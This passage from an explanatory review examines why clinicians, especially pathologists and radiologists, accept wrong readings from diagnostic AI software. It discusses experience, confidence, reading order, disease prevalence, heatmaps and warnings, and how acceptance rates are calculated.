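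Most of this evidence for the benefit of experience concerns false alarms. The aneurysm study included no aneurysms that the AI had missed. The mammography researchers report that inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow suggestions that were too high, but they don't report the same for suggestions that were too low. An experienced reader can recognize that a flagged vessel is a normal loop, but her knowledge can't help with a part of the image she doesn't examine. The breast screening readers whom Taib and colleagues tested were also experienced, yet they found far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they used it.

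### Confidence

In the tumor cell experiment, each additional point of confidence in the unaided read, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.03 less reliance on the AI, a result at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.050). Each additional point of confidence in the assisted read, however, was associated with 0.08 more reliance (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.12).

Rosbach and colleagues interpret the second result as a sign that people who feel reassured by an AI align their answers more closely with it. But agreeing with the AI could equally have made participants more confident, because they rated their confidence when they submitted their answer, after seeing the AI's estimate. Someone whose answer nearly matched the AI's had a reason to feel sure of it.

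A pathologist's confidence in an AI-assisted diagnosis is poor evidence that they checked it independently. Participants' average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 with the AI, although some of its estimates were badly wrong. The greater confidence of pathologists in the Utrecht prostate trial could therefore reflect better diagnoses, agreement with the software, or both.

### What readers know about the AI

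Telling pathologists how accurate a program is and how it works may not change how they use it. *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions* (Meyer, Khademi and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier online experiment in which 116 pathologists and pathology students graded 12 prostate biopsies. They worked without AI, with its recommendations, or with its recommendations and information about its accuracy and method. The AI raised accuracy from 87% to 92%, and the added information made no significant difference.

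Meyer and colleagues conclude that pathologists are willing to rely on AI regardless of accuracy or explanations. That conclusion is too strong for an average over 12 biopsies, because the information could have made participants more cautious about both wrong and right recommendations, leaving the average unchanged. CAP Today reports that the researchers recruited through an open Facebook group and did not verify anyone's credentials. Every pathologist in the 2025 larynx study received a tutorial and a written guide, so that study can't show whether instruction helps.

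Experience with a program may influence readers more than a description of it. Dratsch's radiologists began with ten correct suggestions, and the radiologists in the aneurysm study began with five correct detections, which the researchers had chosen partly to build trust. Neither experiment had a group that started with mistakes, so the effect of starting with correct results is unknown. A senior radiologist involved in an earlier pilot study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), warned that many colleagues might distrust AI because older detection software had disappointed them.

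People can learn from an AI's mistakes only if they notice them. In a study by Rainey and colleagues, the program was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. The researchers never told participants the correct diagnosis, but average trust in the program still fell from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. Participants must have disagreed with the program often enough to doubt it. A pathologist who accepts a false negative doesn't notice the error, so it gives her no reason to trust the program less.

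Assumptions about the developer's priorities can have a similar effect. Many readers in the aneurysm study assumed the company had designed its program to miss as little as possible, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might overlook. Pathologists could reasonably believe the same of their software, since its developers often accept extra false alarms to reduce misses. But a program with a low miss rate can still wrongly label a slide "benign".

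Patient information can give a reader a reason to doubt the AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues argue that full automation may not be best when people know things about a case that the AI doesn't. Participants in the tumor cell and larynx experiments had no patient information, so they couldn't use it to catch mistakes, as pathologists normally can.

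### Reading before or after the AI

In an experiment with radiologists, reading the image before seeing the AI's advice made little difference to how often they followed wrong advice. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Pesapane and colleagues found that radiologists followed wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it from the start and in 61 of 180 (34%) when they saw it after making their own reading. The true effect of reading first could be anywhere from a decrease of about 12 percentage points to an increase of about 8 (calculated here at 95% confidence, treating the cases as independent).

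The two percentages also measure different things. When radiologists saw the advice after making their own reading, a case counted only if they gave up a correct first answer. When they saw the advice first, they had no earlier answer to give up, so the 36% may include radiologists who would have made the same mistake unaided. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the share of wrong final answers could even have been higher among radiologists who made their own reading before seeing the advice.

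Reading without the AI first also takes time. In the aneurysm study, readers were instructed to look at the AI's marks before the scan, and average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds, or by 24% (calculated here). A pathologist who must finish her own search before seeing the AI's result would probably lose most of such a saving.

### How rare the disease is

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, according to Jeremy Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard Medical School quoted by Hall. He puts the prevalence of cancer in North American breast screening at about 0.4%. If software removed half the cases, all of them normal, the prevalence among the rest would still be only 0.8%.

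Readers in an experiment may expect disease in half the cases. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, half the mammograms showed cancer, about 125 times Wolfe's screening figure (calculated here). Readers who expect this much disease will probably search harder, with or without AI, so such experiments could underestimate how many cancers readers miss in practice.

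The difference should matter less for prostate biopsies, a large share of which contain cancer, than for cervical screening, where most slides are normal. None of the experiments on pathologists varied the prevalence of disease while keeping the AI's errors the same. Such an experiment would show whether rarity makes pathologists more willing to accept a false negative or only more likely to miss the disease unaided.

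### Safeguards tested on clinicians

Heatmaps have produced the largest reported reduction in accepted errors, but the results conflict. In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often when they were given explanations that included heatmaps, whether or not they saw the AI first. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0% for junior radiologists who saw the AI first. Senior radiologists still followed wrong advice in about one case in six, so the explanations removed most of the gap between the two groups.

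In Rainey's experiment, readers' accuracy on abnormal X-rays fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after they saw the AI's heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after they saw its diagnosis. A heatmap may help a reader reject a diagnosis based on the wrong spot, but it is less useful when the program has overlooked the disease. Pesapane's study also manipulated cases to make the AI's advice wrong. If the heatmaps did not fit that advice, the errors may have been easier to catch than real ones.

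Displaying a program's confidence score is useful only if the score is low when the program is wrong. The larynx program gave low scores to all six carcinomas it missed, although the study could not show that the scores helped anyone. Rainey's program, however, classified one abnormal examination as normal with 99.3% confidence. Seeing that score would have made a reader who trusted high scores more likely to accept the mistake.

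Dratsch suggested showing probabilities, teaching users how the system reaches its results and making them feel accountable for their own decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). His experiment tested none of these. Accountability could even lead readers to accept more false alarms. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding they doubted because of possible legal consequences. The radiologists in Bernstein's study ordered more unnecessary scans when they knew the AI's results would stay on file.

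A general warning alone offers little protection. Lyell and colleagues told every student in their study that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check them against the drug reference. When the alerts were wrong, students still missed the dangerous prescription in 78% of scenarios, compared with 49% without alerts, and withheld the safe drug in 64%, compared with 7%. The study had no unwarned group for comparison, so the students might have done even worse without the warning.

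Nearly all the students at least started to follow the instruction. In the scenarios with an interruption, the dose calculation appeared only after a student had opened the drug reference. In the scenario with wrong alerts, 116 of the 120 students opened it, but 92 of those 116 still missed the dangerous prescription. Some may have looked up only the drug that the software had flagged, and others may have read the relevant entry without recognizing the problem. Advice to "check the AI" should therefore specify what to check, such as the unmarked parts of the slide.

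Training in how AI works may not be enough to keep pathologists from accepting wrong readings. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians who had received such training. The training may still have helped, since untrained physicians might have done worse. Training with planted errors is more direct, because pathologists who accepted a benign reading of a cancer would then learn of their mistake. None of the experiments described here compared pathologists trained this way with pathologists who weren't.

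Developers could also change the software so that it misses fewer cancers. According to AuntMinnie, Taib and colleagues recommend setting detection thresholds to minimize false negatives, because readers can dismiss false alarms. They also say that the number of marks should not increase, which is hard to achieve because a lower threshold normally produces more of them. Readers took a median of 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds on those with none, though the marked mammograms may also have been harder to read.

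Any safeguard that makes pathologists more skeptical of the AI can also lead them to dismiss correct warnings. In the earlier invented example with 4,000 cancers, the AI missed 80, and pathologists accepted 16 of those misses. A safeguard that halved the acceptance rate would prevent 8 missed diagnoses. But the AI correctly flagged the other 3,920 cancers, and pathologists dismissed 1% of them. If the safeguard raised this to 1.2%, they would miss about 8 more cancers, which would cancel the benefit (calculated here). A trial that measured only how often pathologists accept wrong advice would make such a safeguard look successful.

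### Changes in behavior and changes in the calculation

Some factors change the published percentage without changing readers' willingness to follow an AI. The most important is the AI's error rate, since readers have fewer chances to accept a mistake when the AI makes fewer of them.

Differences in unaided skill can hide a real difference in how readily readers give up right answers, because more skilled readers have more right answers to lose. Suppose an AI is wrong on 100 slides. A junior pathologist would get 60 of them right alone but gives up 30 of those answers after seeing the AI's readings. A senior would get 90 right alone and also gives up 30. The rate per AI error is 30% for both, but the junior has lost half of the right answers and the senior a third. Studies that report only the rate per AI error or per assisted read can therefore miss the protective effect of experience.

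The measured rate of acceptance also depends on which decision a study scores. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation, radiology residents chose both a BI-RADS category and a plan for the patient. Among cases where the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the resident gave the right category, residents followed the AI to a wrong plan 19.4% of the time. They gave a wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations. Scoring only the categories would have missed the wrong plans that accompanied correct categories.

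Experience, heatmaps and perhaps time pressure seem to change how readers respond to a wrong reading. Case difficulty probably changes both that response and the number of right answers readers could lose. On poorly differentiated liver tumors, pathologists started with fewer right answers and also seemed to give up a larger share of them when the advice was wrong. A lower detection threshold mainly reduces the number of misses by the AI, at least at first, so a laboratory that adopts one should see fewer accepted misses even if its pathologists defer to each remaining miss as often as before.
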